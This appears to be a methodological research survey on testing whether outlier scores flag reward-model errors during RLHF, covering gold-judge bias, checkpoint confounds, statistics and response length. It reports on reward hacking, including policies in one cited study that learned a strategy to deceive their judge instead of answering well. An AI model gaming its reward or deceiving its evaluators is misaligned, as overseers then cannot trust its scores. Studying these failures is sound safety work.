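The gap is positive when the proxy overrates a response and negative when it underrates one. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking by large positive gaps but measures a policy's misalignment by the average absolute gap, which also counts underrated responses. Zhang and colleagues also used the absolute difference in their leverage experiment.

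An outlier score can correlate with the absolute gap but not with the signed gap. For example, if responses with a score of 1 have gaps of +1 and −1, and responses with a score of 3 have gaps of +3 and −3, the score correlates perfectly with the absolute gap and not at all with the signed gap. The error bound for leverage limits the size of an error but not its direction, so it gives reason to expect a correlation only with the absolute gap. But underrated responses are a minor problem for RLHF, because the policy learns to avoid them.

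Absolute gaps are also more sensitive to the zero point. If two responses have gaps of −2 and 1, the first has the larger absolute gap, but adding 2 to all proxy rewards changes the gaps to 0 and 3 and reverses the order. The same offset doesn't affect a correlation with the signed gap.

Optimization favors overrated responses, so the two measures may converge in practice. The clearest numbers come from rubric-based training, in which a language model judge marks each criterion on a checklist as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Two judges using the same checklist share a scale, so the gap between their rewards can be measured without aligning the scales first.

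*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models against a cheap judge, GPT-4o mini, and graded the results with a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. After 600 steps of training the 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, the cheap judge accepted and the gold judge rejected 41.5% of all criteria, while the reverse happened for 2.5%. The signed gap was therefore 39 percentage points, and the total disagreement was 44. On science questions, the two kinds of disagreement came to 43.4% and 0.1%. These figures describe a heavily optimized policy, and responses that the cheap judge underrates could be much more common early in training or in a best-of-n pool.

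### How gold errors bias the test

Let $s$ be the outlier score, and write the gold reward as the true reward plus an error $g$. With all rewards on a common scale,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(s,\ \text{proxy}-\text{gold}) = \operatorname{Cov}(s,\ \text{proxy}-\text{truth}) - \operatorname{Cov}(s,\ g)$$

The test measures the left side, but the quantity of interest is the first term on the right. If the gold model overrates unusual responses, $\operatorname{Cov}(s,g)$ is positive and makes a good outlier score look worse than it is. For example, if the true covariance and $\operatorname{Cov}(s,g)$ are both 0.4, the measured covariance is 0. If the gold model underrates unusual responses, $\operatorname{Cov}(s,g)$ is negative and makes a bad score look good. A score with a true covariance of 0 has a measured covariance of 0.4 if $\operatorname{Cov}(s,g)$ is −0.4.

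A constant error in the gold model is not a problem, because it has no covariance with anything. Random gold error that is unrelated to the outlier score and to the proxy's errors leaves the covariance between the score and the gap unchanged, but it adds variance to the gap, which lowers the correlation. If the gold model's errors vary as much as the proxy's, the correlation falls by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, for example from 0.5 to 0.35.

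Yang and colleagues rely on this argument. On the medical questions, the gold judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. They point out that a judge with a fixed bias could shift a curve but couldn't make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises, so they interpret only the divergence, not the size of the gap. They acknowledge that the argument fails if the gold judge's errors change with the policy, which is the case in which $g$ can correlate with an outlier score.

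$g$ matters when the result is meant to hold for human preferences, or when the proxy learned from human labels and the gold model only grades the responses. It doesn't matter in a synthetic experiment that only measures how far the proxy departs from the model that labeled its training data.

A comparison between two feature spaces has its own version of the problem. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are outlier scores from the two spaces, both scaled to the same variance, the difference between their measured covariances is

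$$\operatorname{Cov}(s_1-s_2,\ \text{proxy}-\text{truth}) - \operatorname{Cov}(s_1-s_2,\ g)$$

The gold model biases the comparison only if it errs more on responses that are unusual in one space than on responses that are unusual in the other, because errors that relate equally to both scores cancel out.

### Where gold errors come from

Such a one-sided bias most likely comes from a shared backbone, the pretrained network from which several models derive. If the gold model and the pretrained encoder have the same backbone, the gold model also has to extrapolate on responses that are unusual for the encoder. Its errors will then relate more closely to the encoder's outlier score than to the reward model's. Whether this helps or hurts the encoder depends on whether the gold model overrates or underrates these responses.

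If the gold model shares its backbone with the proxy, the two are likely to make some of the same errors. Shared errors cancel in the gap between their rewards, as they do in ensemble disagreement, so when an outlier score flags a response with such an error, the flag appears to be a false positive. Gao and colleagues list the correlation between reward models as a reason that results from the synthetic setting might not carry over to real settings. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the policy and all ten reward models had the same backbone. Zhang and colleagues used a gold model and a proxy from the LLaMA family.

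Unfamiliar inputs are a problem for the gold model as well as the proxy. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of RLHF, and in each round they collected new labels on the latest policy's responses and retrained the proxy. The gold model was AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, the proxies had 70 or 160 million parameters, and most results are averages over eight random seeds. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. Responses this far from the starting policy are probably also far from the gold model's training data, so there is little reason to trust their exact gold rewards, though the decline may well be real.

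In later rounds the policy reached similar KL divergences without the gold reward falling below zero, as long as each round restarted from the SFT model. These rounds would be a good test for outlier scores. If the reference set contains only SFT responses, the score might be just as high in every round, even though the proxy has become more accurate. It should fall if the new training responses are added to the reference set.

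In the same study, Wolf and colleagues were concerned that average rewards hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, so they standardized the proxy and gold rewards and compared their distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In every round, the discrepancy fell and then rose again at high KL divergence, with the sharpest rise in the first round. But this measure doesn't compare the two rewards response by response, so it can't identify which responses an outlier score should flag. If the proxy gives three responses rewards of −1, 0 and 1 and the gold model gives them 1, 0 and −1, the discrepancy is zero even though the rankings are opposite.

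Length and format can also cause errors, and when the judge is a language model, these errors depend on what it is asked as well as on the model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models compare a trained policy with its base model on medical questions. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used a checklist, but preferred the base model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 2.91 points less concise and 0.85 points less factually correct.

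About 90% of the checklists' weight was on criteria that reward a response for including something, which would explain this result. An outlier score that flagged the long answers would seem inaccurate if the checklist score were the gold reward, but accurate if the overall judgment were.

The most serious case is a policy whose gains in gold reward are not real. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores and then optimized policies against those smaller judges. When the smaller judges gave a score directly, the gold score rose and then fell, as usual. When they reasoned first, the gold score kept rising. But the team inspected more than 100 responses from one such policy, and all of them used the same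 strategy to deceive the judge instead of answering well. Changing the judge's instructions to counter this strategy didn't help.

In that situation the proxy and gold rewards are both high, and the gap between them is small. An outlier score would probably be high too, because the responses are so strange, and the test would count this as a mistake. The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. When the team skipped that step for a judge with 4 billion parameters, its agreement with the gold judge barely changed (85.1 instead of 85.9 out of 100), but policies trained against it showed ordinary reward hacking. A proxy that imitates its gold model more closely may be more likely to be fooled by the same exploits, but agreement on ordinary responses doesn't reveal whether it is.

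### Choosing and checking the gold model

Many studies justify their gold model by its size. Coste and colleagues, for example, considered a 7-billion-parameter model reasonable because it was much larger than any of their proxies. A larger model is harder for the proxy to imitate perfectly, so the proxy makes the errors that the experiment needs. But size doesn't make the gold model's errors independent of the proxy's, so some recent studies choose a gold model from a different model family.

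| Study | Proxy | Gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Pythia, 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters | AlpacaFarm reward model, 7 billion |
| Wolf and colleagues | Pythia, 70 and 160 million | AlpacaFarm reward model, 7 billion |
| Wen and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion | Each of the ten reward models in turn |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7 to 14 billion | gpt-oss-120b |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | GPT-4o mini or gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 |
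| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

The choice of gold model can determine whether any overoptimization appears. In Wen and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, the gold reward hardly fell for any proxy when the gold model was trained with no flipped labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly all of them when the gold model was trained with 15% of labels flipped.

A second gold model provides a cheap check on the first. If their errors are $g_1$ and $g_2$, then

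$$\operatorname{Cov}(s,\ \text{gold}_1-\text{gold}_2) = \operatorname{Cov}(s,g_1)-\operatorname{Cov}(s,g_2)$$

The true reward cancels, so researchers can compute this from the scores they already have. A value clearly different from zero shows that at least one gold model's errors are related to the outlier score. A value near zero is less informative, because both gold models could have the same bias. Liu and colleagues chose not to use a Qwen3 model as the gold judge, yet their deceptive policy also won about 90% of creative writing comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 was the judge.

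A panel also shows where gold models disagree. Mahmoud and colleagues counted a criterion as wrongly credited only if all three judges rejected it, which makes their figures lower bounds. In training against GPT-4o mini on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrongly credited rose from 39% to 65%. In training against gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Dropping every response on which the gold models disagree would be risky in an outlier test, because those responses are likely to include the most unusual ones. Reporting the correlation with and without them would show how much the result depends on them.

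Judges also differ most in quality on disputed cases. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated graders, reports that the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from about 56% to 85% (chance is 50%) on the harder half of disputed checklist items. It concludes that these judges mostly err by accepting too much. If they do this more often for unusual responses, a gold standard based on their judgments will make outlier scores look worse than they are.

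For math problems, a reference answer can replace the gold model's reward, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes for the small samples it uses for calibration. Because each answer is either right or wrong, the natural test is to take responses to the same problem that have similar proxy rewards and check whether the wrong ones have higher outlier scores. This test covers only tasks with a definite answer, and formatting can affect the result, as it may have on GSM8K.

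Human labels are the most direct check, but they are expensive, so it matters which responses people label. The responses where the proxy and gold scores differ most are an obvious place to start. If people side with the proxy on one of these, the gold model is wrong. But choosing responses with large gaps selects for gold errors as well as proxy errors. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, gold error makes up half of the gap on average, even for the largest gaps.

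Labeling only the largest gaps would also miss the deceptive responses that Liu and colleagues found, because both models rated those highly. The sample should therefore include responses with a high outlier score and a small gap, and some chosen at random to estimate how common each kind of error is. People also disagree with each other, which limits what any gold model can achieve. Each model on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel matched human graders with an F1 score of about 80%, which is within the range of agreement between human graders. The F1 score balances missed and wrongly accepted criteria.

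## Whether a correlation along a training run holds for single responses

The simplest test is to correlate the saved responses' reward gaps with their outlier scores over the whole training run. But as with leverage in the PPO experiment, the two could correlate just because both rise as training continues, even if the responses with high outlier scores at any one checkpoint are no worse than the others.

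### Splitting the covariance

Let $s$ be a response's outlier score, $\Delta$ its reward gap and $t$ the checkpoint it comes from. If every checkpoint contributes the same number of responses, the covariance over the whole run is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(s,\Delta)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}(\bar s_t,\bar\Delta_t)}_{\text{between checkpoints}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t\big[\operatorname{Cov}(s,\Delta\mid t)\big]}_{\text{within checkpoints}}$$

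where $\bar s_t$ and $\bar\Delta_t$ are the averages at checkpoint $t$. The between-checkpoint part comes from the shared trend. The within-checkpoint part is positive only if, among responses from the same policy, those with higher scores tend to have larger gaps.

Suppose a run has three checkpoints with mean outlier scores of 1, 2 and 3 and mean gaps of 0, 1 and 2. Within each checkpoint, scores and gaps both have a variance of 0.25 and are uncorrelated. The between-checkpoint covariance is 2/3 and the within-checkpoint covariance is zero. Both variables have a total variance of 2/3 + 0.25, so the pooled correlation is

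$$\frac{2/3+0}{2/3+0.25}\approx 0.73$$

The correlation between the checkpoint averages is exactly 1. Yet at every checkpoint the score is useless for deciding which responses to distrust.

A score can pass this test even if it ranks the responses within each checkpoint in exactly the wrong order. If scores and gaps had a correlation of −1 within each checkpoint, the pooled correlation would still be about +0.45. The pooled correlation also depends on the length of the run. When there is no correlation within checkpoints, extending the run to five checkpoints in the same pattern raises the pooled correlation from 0.73 to 0.89.

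Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. In an example from *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness* (2022), every user's list ranks one group of items below another, but the lower-ranked group has the better average position over all users, 4.3 against 4.7. The system ranks relevant items better for some users than for others, and the two groups are unevenly spread across those users.

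Prompts can cause the same problem as checkpoints, as with the coding questions whose answers all had large gaps and high outlier scores. To separate the two effects, researchers need several responses to each prompt at each checkpoint.

Researchers who test automatic metrics for machine translation against human ratings face the same choice. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) distinguishes correlations grouped by item, grouped by system, and not grouped at all. For reward models, an item corresponds to a prompt and a translation system to a checkpoint.

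Translation research also uses "sentinel" metrics, which are given only part of the information, as controls. One sentinel in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) scores a translation from the source text alone, so every translation of a sentence gets the same score. It scored 0.000 on two measures of metric quality, but on another it scored 0.262 and ranked 13th. A measure that compares translations of different sentences can give such a metric credit for recognizing difficult sentences. The equivalent control for an outlier score is to replace each response's score with the average score for its prompt. If the correlation hardly changes, the outlier score mostly identifies difficult prompts.

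### Which use needs which part

If the average outlier score starts to climb when the gold reward starts to fall, it's a good signal for stopping training early, whether or not it ranks single responses correctly.

A penalty on individual responses needs the ranking among responses to the same prompt. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive such a penalty for a reward that is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Their pessimistic reward is $\mu - \sigma^2/2\tau$, where $\tau$ is the KL coefficient, and they point out that it helps only if the variance tracks real uncertainty about the reward. The policy that maximizes a reward $r$ under a KL penalty is

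$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

If every response to a prompt has the same variance, the penalty multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. Normalizing the probabilities to sum to 1 cancels this factor, so the penalty has no effect.

The cancellation is easy to see in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces a response. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses to a request for a brief tip. A good short answer gets a reward of 8 and a padded one gets 20. The group average is 9, so the advantages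 are −0.15 for the short answer and +1.66 for the padded one.

Subtracting 5 from all four rewards leaves every advantage unchanged. Subtracting 8 from the padded answer's reward alone lowers the average to 7, which gives the short answer a positive advantage. The penalty therefore works only if the padded answer has a higher outlier score than the other answers to that prompt.

Pan and colleagues multiply each advantage by a weight that falls as uncertainty rises. In their example, this shrinks the padded answer's advantage, but the short answer's advantage stays negative because the formula still subtracts the original average of 9. The weight also reflects uncertainty that all responses to a prompt share. By their formula, if noise is equal for all responses and makes up half of the reward variance, every advantage in the group shrinks to 71% of its usual size. Differences in uncertainty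 between prompts are therefore useful for weighting, though not for a subtracted penalty.

Best-of-n sampling also chooses among answers to a single prompt. Yu and colleagues improved its results by penalizing prediction error, which is evidence that their score ranks answers to the same prompt usefully. However, the score may measure answer quality rather than reward error.

Much of the other evidence for outlier scores concerns the trend over training. Zhang and colleagues plotted uncertainty against the reward difference for samples from successive stages of PPO. *Pessimism's Paradox* correlates disagreement with the gap using two time series of averages, so even an exact value would not show whether the two are related across single responses. Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 labels for single responses from the same policy, but their comparison still mixes different prompts.

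### Reported correlations with actual error

Some methods assume that uncertainty is related to error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, for instance, explicitly assumes that some function of uncertainty bounds the size of reward errors. The few direct measurements suggest that the relation is weak on ordinary data.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used an early form of the synthetic setup. They trained an oracle on a full dataset of human comparisons between summaries, then trained ensembles on part of the data with labels sampled from the oracle's probabilities. Each ensemble's members started from the same pretrained language model but had different output layers and different samples of the data. For a pair of summaries, the error was the KL divergence between the preference probabilities of the ensemble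 and the oracle, and the uncertainty was the variance of the members' probabilities.

The Spearman rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.25 with 3 ensemble members and only 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving put the share of variance explained at about 13%. Using the ensemble's variance to choose which pairs to label also worked no better than choosing at random. The predicted probabilities were still well calibrated on average, so good calibration doesn't imply that individual errors can be found from uncertainty. Gleave and Irving suspect that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network are too similar to disagree where they should.

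These correlations come from fixed datasets, so no training trend inflates them. They also stay well below 1 even for the best possible score. Suppose half of the responses have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the other half have errors with a standard deviation of 3, and the score equals the standard deviation exactly. Its Pearson correlation with the absolute error is only about 0.51, because many responses with the larger standard deviation still happen to have small errors. Averaging over the responses at each checkpoint removes most of this randomness, so correlations between checkpoint averages look much stronger than correlations between single responses, even when the score does work on single responses.

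The relation can also change during optimization. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter proxies on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, changing only the random seed. The Pearson correlation between the proxies' disagreement and the gold reward was −0.05 on samples from the starting policy and −0.70 on samples from a policy trained to make the proxies disagree. They conclude that high disagreement indicates poor responses but low disagreement is little help in ranking responses, so penalizing disagreement throughout training may just add noise.

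The −0.70 is a correlation with the gold reward, not with the reward gap. Some negative correlation also follows automatically if the second proxy tracks the gold reward at all, because the measure of disagreement is the first proxy's reward minus a multiple of the second's, so it is high when the second proxy gives a low reward. Still, the contrast is a good reason to report a separate correlation for each checkpoint, since early responses may have scores too similar to be worth ranking.

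Pan and colleagues instead measured how much error remains after dropping the most uncertain half of the responses. They used three public datasets with numerical ratings, so the error is the difference between the predicted and actual rating. On HelpSteer, which rates helpfulness, a randomly chosen half had a mean squared error of 0.611. The least uncertain half had an error of 0.437 with Monte Carlo dropout and 0.387 with their own method, which predicts a range of possible ratings for each response.

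Part of this improvement may come from keeping responses that are easy to predict. With dropout, $R^2$ (the share of the variance in ratings that the predictions explain) rose only from 0.357 to 0.369. Dividing the mean squared error by $1-R^2$ gives the variance of the actual ratings, which was about 0.95 in the random half and 0.69 in the half that dropout kept. The kept responses had more similar ratings, which makes large errors less likely. The methods also make different predictions, so a lower error on the kept responses could reflect a more accurate reward model. A gold-reward test can avoid this second problem by applying every outlier score to the same proxy.

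All three studies pool different prompts, so none of them shows whether uncertainty ranks the responses to a single prompt by their error.

### Baselines without reward information

The training step number is the simplest baseline because it contains no information about any response. In the three-checkpoint example, its correlation with the gap is 0.85, higher than the outlier score's 0.73, because it has no random variation within a checkpoint. The outlier score's pooled correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

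KL divergence from the starting policy is a stronger baseline, because it measures how far the policy has actually moved. For single responses, the counterpart is the log ratio

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This ratio varies within a checkpoint and between responses to the same prompt, so it can be tested against the outlier score on ranking as well as on the trend. Zhang and colleagues plotted the rewards against the step number and the square root of the KL divergence. The same data would be enough to compare leverage with both baselines.

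To test whether the outlier score helps rank responses, one can regress the gap on the score and the log ratio, with a separate intercept for each combination of checkpoint and prompt. The intercepts account for the trend across checkpoints and the differences between prompts. If the coefficient on the outlier score then falls to zero, the score doesn't help predict the gap beyond what the log ratio already predicts, at least in a linear model.

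To test whether the average outlier score is useful for early stopping, researchers should set a threshold on some training runs, apply it to others, and measure how far the gold reward at the stopping point falls below its peak. They should then compare the result with stopping at a fixed step number and at a fixed KL divergence. The runs have to overoptimize at different times, or a fixed step number will work almost perfectly. In the iterated experiments of Wolf and colleagues, for example, a KL limit set in the first round could stop later rounds too early.

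### Choosing a statistic

Pearson and Spearman correlations can differ widely. Suppose five responses have outlier scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 and gaps of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 20. The Pearson correlation is 0.96 and the Spearman correlation is 0. Both would be −1 without the last response. If that response is degenerate text, the outlier score is highest for the one serious error but ranks the ordinary responses in reverse order of their gaps. Reporting both correlations would reveal this.

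For a penalty on responses, the most relevant statistic is the Spearman correlation among responses to the same prompt at the same checkpoint, averaged over prompts. Reward models can add an arbitrary constant to all rewards for a prompt, but this does not change the correlation. The estimate from a single prompt is very noisy. With eight responses per prompt and no real relation, it has a standard deviation of about 0.38, while the average over 500 independent prompts has a standard error of about 0.017.

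AUROC suits a score that flags responses for human review, with large-gap responses instead of outliers as the positive class. Researchers should define a large gap in advance and compute AUROC separately for each checkpoint, because the trend over training inflates a pooled AUROC just as it inflates a pooled correlation.

An outlier score with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms when large gaps are rare. If 1% of responses have large gaps, and a threshold catches 90% of them while flagging 10% of the rest, only about one in twelve flagged responses has a large gap. A more practical measure is the error that remains after dropping the responses with the highest outlier scores, compared with the error after dropping the same number at random.

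| Use of the score | What to compare | Main statistic | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Checkpoints in new training runs | Gold reward lost at the stopping point | Fixed step, fixed KL |
| Penalty in training or best-of-n | Responses to the same prompt | Average within-prompt Spearman correlation | Log ratio |
| Flagging for human review | All responses at one checkpoint | AUROC and remaining error | Random choice, log ratio, prompt average |

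### Uncertainty in the comparison

Neighboring checkpoints are not independent data. The policy changes little in ten PPO steps, so the average score and gap at step 510 are close to those at step 500. The extra points from saving checkpoints more often therefore add hardly any evidence.

A run of 1,500 steps with a checkpoint every ten steps has 150 checkpoints. If each average has a correlation of 0.95 between one checkpoint and the next, a standard approximation gives about eight independent points. A correlation of 0.5 between the two averages would be very strong evidence of a relation with 150 independent points, but with eight its p-value is about 0.2. The approximation assumes that neither average has a trend, so the problem is worse when both keep rising. Correlating the changes from one checkpoint to the next removes a steady trend, but only repeated training runs show whether the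 relation recurs.

To compare two feature spaces, researchers can use a paired bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data:

1. Train several proxies and policies with different random seeds, using the same test prompts for all of them.
2. Compute both outlier scores for every saved response.
3. Draw a random sample of seeds and a random sample of prompts, both with replacement and as large as the original sets. Keep all checkpoints and responses for each selected combination of seed and prompt.
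4. Calculate the chosen statistic for each feature space on this sample and take the difference.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

Keeping the checkpoints together prevents the bootstrap from treating them as independent. Using the same seeds and prompts for both feature spaces makes the comparison more precise, because a difficult prompt tends to affect both statistics. If each statistic has a standard error of 0.05 and their sampling errors correlate at 0.9, the standard error of the difference is about 0.022. Treating the two as independent would give 0.071.

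The trend and the within-prompt ranking need separate intervals, because one feature space may track the trend better while the other ranks responses better. For example, pretrained features could respond strongly to a gradual change in style that all responses share, while reward model features might distinguish between answers to the same prompt.

The number of seeds is probably the main limitation. With three seeds, one bootstrap sample in nine consists of a single seed repeated three times, so the interval is unreliable however many prompts there are. Gleave and Irving used five seeds for their confidence intervals. Even with five, all the differences would have the same sign one time in sixteen if neither feature space were better, so each seed's result should be reported alongside the interval.

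## Whether response length explains the correlation

Length could explain a correlation between outlier scores and reward gaps even among responses to the same prompt at the same checkpoint, because those responses still differ in length. Long responses may have large reward gaps, and they may also get high outlier scores just because they are long. A word count would then work as well as the outlier score and take almost no compute.

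### How length links the score and the gap

Optimization usually makes responses longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B policies with PPO on three preference datasets. Average response length grew from 100 to 230 tokens on general questions from WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on technical questions and from 59 to 94 in dialogues. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard GRPO doubled the length of a newer model's responses on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens for Qwen3-8B. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), responses to legal and financial tasks grew from about 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, but another policy's responses shrank from 808 tokens to about one.

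Length changes the gap between proxy and gold reward only if the two models reward length differently. If the proxy reward rises by $b_p$ for each unit of length and the gold reward by $b_g$, the gap changes by $b_p - b_g$. Proxies often reward length too much. The preference data used by Singhal and colleagues favored the longer answer only slightly, but the rewards of models trained on these data had correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 with length. Checklists can have the same effect. Mahmoud and colleagues found that longer responses met more of the criteria that reward including something, while criteria that reward leaving something out had almost no relation to length.

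The remaining link is between length and the features. Many encoders produce a single vector for a text by averaging the vectors of its tokens, which is called mean pooling. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each token's vector as a shared mean $\mu$ plus independent noise of size $\sigma$. The average over $n$ tokens is then

$$\bar h = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,\bar\epsilon$$

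where $\bar\epsilon$ is random noise whose size doesn't depend on $n$. The noise shrinks as the text gets longer, so long texts end up close to $\mu$ and to each other, whatever they are about.

In this model, longer responses would look less unusual, so the outlier score would fall as the policy became more verbose. If the reference responses all have $n_0$ tokens and there are $k$ features, the expected squared Mahalanobis distance of a response with $n$ tokens is $k\,n_0/n$. With 768 features and reference responses of 100 tokens, this distance is 768 for another 100-token response and 384 for a 200-token one.

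Real tokens aren't independent, however, and the actual effect can go either way. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to various lengths, averaged the token vectors from DeBERTa, and subtracted the average vector of the whole collection. The average cosine similarity between comments was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150, because very short and very long comments each occupied their own region away from the overall mean. A Mahalanobis distance might therefore be high for both. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes the crowding of long texts mainly to changes of content within them rather than to length itself. If that is right, a response that repeats itself and one of the same length that moves between topics could have quite different outlier scores.

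Using a single token's vector instead of an average doesn't remove the influence of length. Mitra and Kumar also tested CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Caption length explained 21% of the variance in similarity when they used the final token's vector, and less than 1% when they used mean pooling. *LMK > CLS* (2026) found that the vector of a summary token at the start of a text mostly reflects the early part of the text, especially when the text is long, so padding at the end of a response may barely affect it.

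### Why pretrained features may be more exposed

Fine-tuning RoBERTa as a classifier made sentence length harder to recover from its features. If preference training does the same, outlier scores from a pretrained encoder will depend more on length than those from the reward model. The encoder's scores could then correlate more strongly with the gap without being any better at detecting errors unrelated to length.

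But preference training doesn't always remove information about length, since Fein and colleagues found a length direction in reward model features. Outlier scores from the reward model may therefore depend on length too. On RewardBench 2, length had a Spearman correlation of 0.611 with the reward from an older DeBERTa-based model and 0.267 with the reward from a newer Llama-based one.

A direct test is to correlate each outlier score with length on responses from the starting policy, before optimization can link length with error. Training a probe to predict length from the features is less informative, because it can show that the features encode length but not how much length affects the distance.

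A second test is to cut long responses to several lengths and compute both scores for each version, using the same pooling method in both networks. Cut-off responses are themselves unusual, so this test works best for comparing the two feature spaces with each other. The result may also depend on the encoder. In Liu and Shu's truncation experiment, the average similarity without centering rose from 0.904 to 0.968 in DeBERTa and from 0.452 to 0.612 in BGE, but it hardly changed in mpnet. BGE and mpnet differed even though both were trained to measure sentence similarity.

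### An example in which the ranking flips

The partial correlation between an outlier score $s$ and the gap $\Delta$ is the correlation that remains after removing the linear effect of length $L$ from both:

$$r_{s\Delta\cdot L} = \frac{r_{s\Delta} - r_{sL}\,r_{\Delta L}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sL}^2)(1-r_{\Delta L}^2)}}$$

Suppose the score from feature space A has a correlation of 0.5 with the gap and 0.7 with length. For space B these correlations are 0.4 and 0.2. Length has a correlation of 0.6 with the gap. The partial correlations are

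$$\frac{0.5 - 0.7\times 0.6}{\sqrt{0.51\times 0.64}} \approx 0.14 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.4 - 0.2\times 0.6}{\sqrt{0.96\times 0.64}} \approx 0.36$$

Space B is clearly better once length is taken into account, although A looks better without it. The last column of the table shows how well the best linear combination of each score and length predicts the gap.

| Predictor | Correlation with gap | After controlling for length | Combined with length |
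|---|---|---|---|
| Space A | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Space B | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Length alone | 0.60 | – | – |

Length alone predicts the gap better than either score does. Adding A to it barely helps, and adding B helps somewhat more.

Length can also hide a real relation between an outlier score and the gap. Several newer reward models penalize verbosity, so the gap may fall as responses get longer. If a score has a correlation of 0.5 with length and 0.1 with the gap, and length has a correlation of −0.4 with the gap, controlling for length raises the score's correlation with the gap from 0.1 to 0.38.

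### Ways to control for length

Partial correlation removes only the linear effect of length. Suppose five responses have lengths of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens, and both their outlier scores and their gaps are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. Length determines both quantities, but its linear correlation with each is zero, so the partial correlation between score and gap is still 1. The U-shaped pattern in the DeBERTa experiment suggests that partial correlation could miss an effect of length in practice.

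A regression with a flexible length term solves this problem. It replaces the log ratio in the earlier regression with a smooth curve in length. The separate intercepts for each prompt matter because some prompts call for longer answers than others. A correction fitted to all prompts together can remove the overall relation with length but still leave one among answers to the same prompt. In best-of-n sampling with 64 responses per prompt, Fein and colleagues found that removing the length direction from the reward model's features lowered the average size of the within-prompt correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04, and did better than a correction based on the overall relation.

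Matching responses by length avoids having to choose a curve for length's effect. Researchers sort responses into narrow length bins and compute the correlation within each. Singhal and colleagues used 20-token bins to measure how much of the proxy reward gain from PPO remained among responses of similar length. Only 2% remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% in the dialogues and 53% on the technical questions.

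Matching only works when both policies produce responses of similar length. On WebGPT, response lengths before and after PPO overlapped little, so the 2% figure comes from a small and unusual part of the data. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept responses shorter, the figure was 15%. Comparing answers from the same checkpoint reduces this problem, and a large best-of-n pool should contain many pairs of similar length for each prompt.

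Liu and Shu used a placebo that would also work for outlier scores. An earlier study had found that conservative users' comments in one Reddit forum became more alike after 2022, compared with liberal users' comments in another. Liu and Shu replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length, which kept only the original's length. The placebo reproduced 81% of the difference between the groups.

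The placebo test replaces each response's outlier score with that of a random response of similar length, but keeps the original response's gap. If the relations are linear, the placebo's expected correlation with the gap is $r_{sL}\,r_{\Delta L}$. This is 0.42 for space A, most of its original 0.5, but only 0.12 for space B. The random responses should come from the starting policy where possible. If they come from the whole training run, the long ones will mostly be from late checkpoints, and the placebo scores will also reflect other changes during training.

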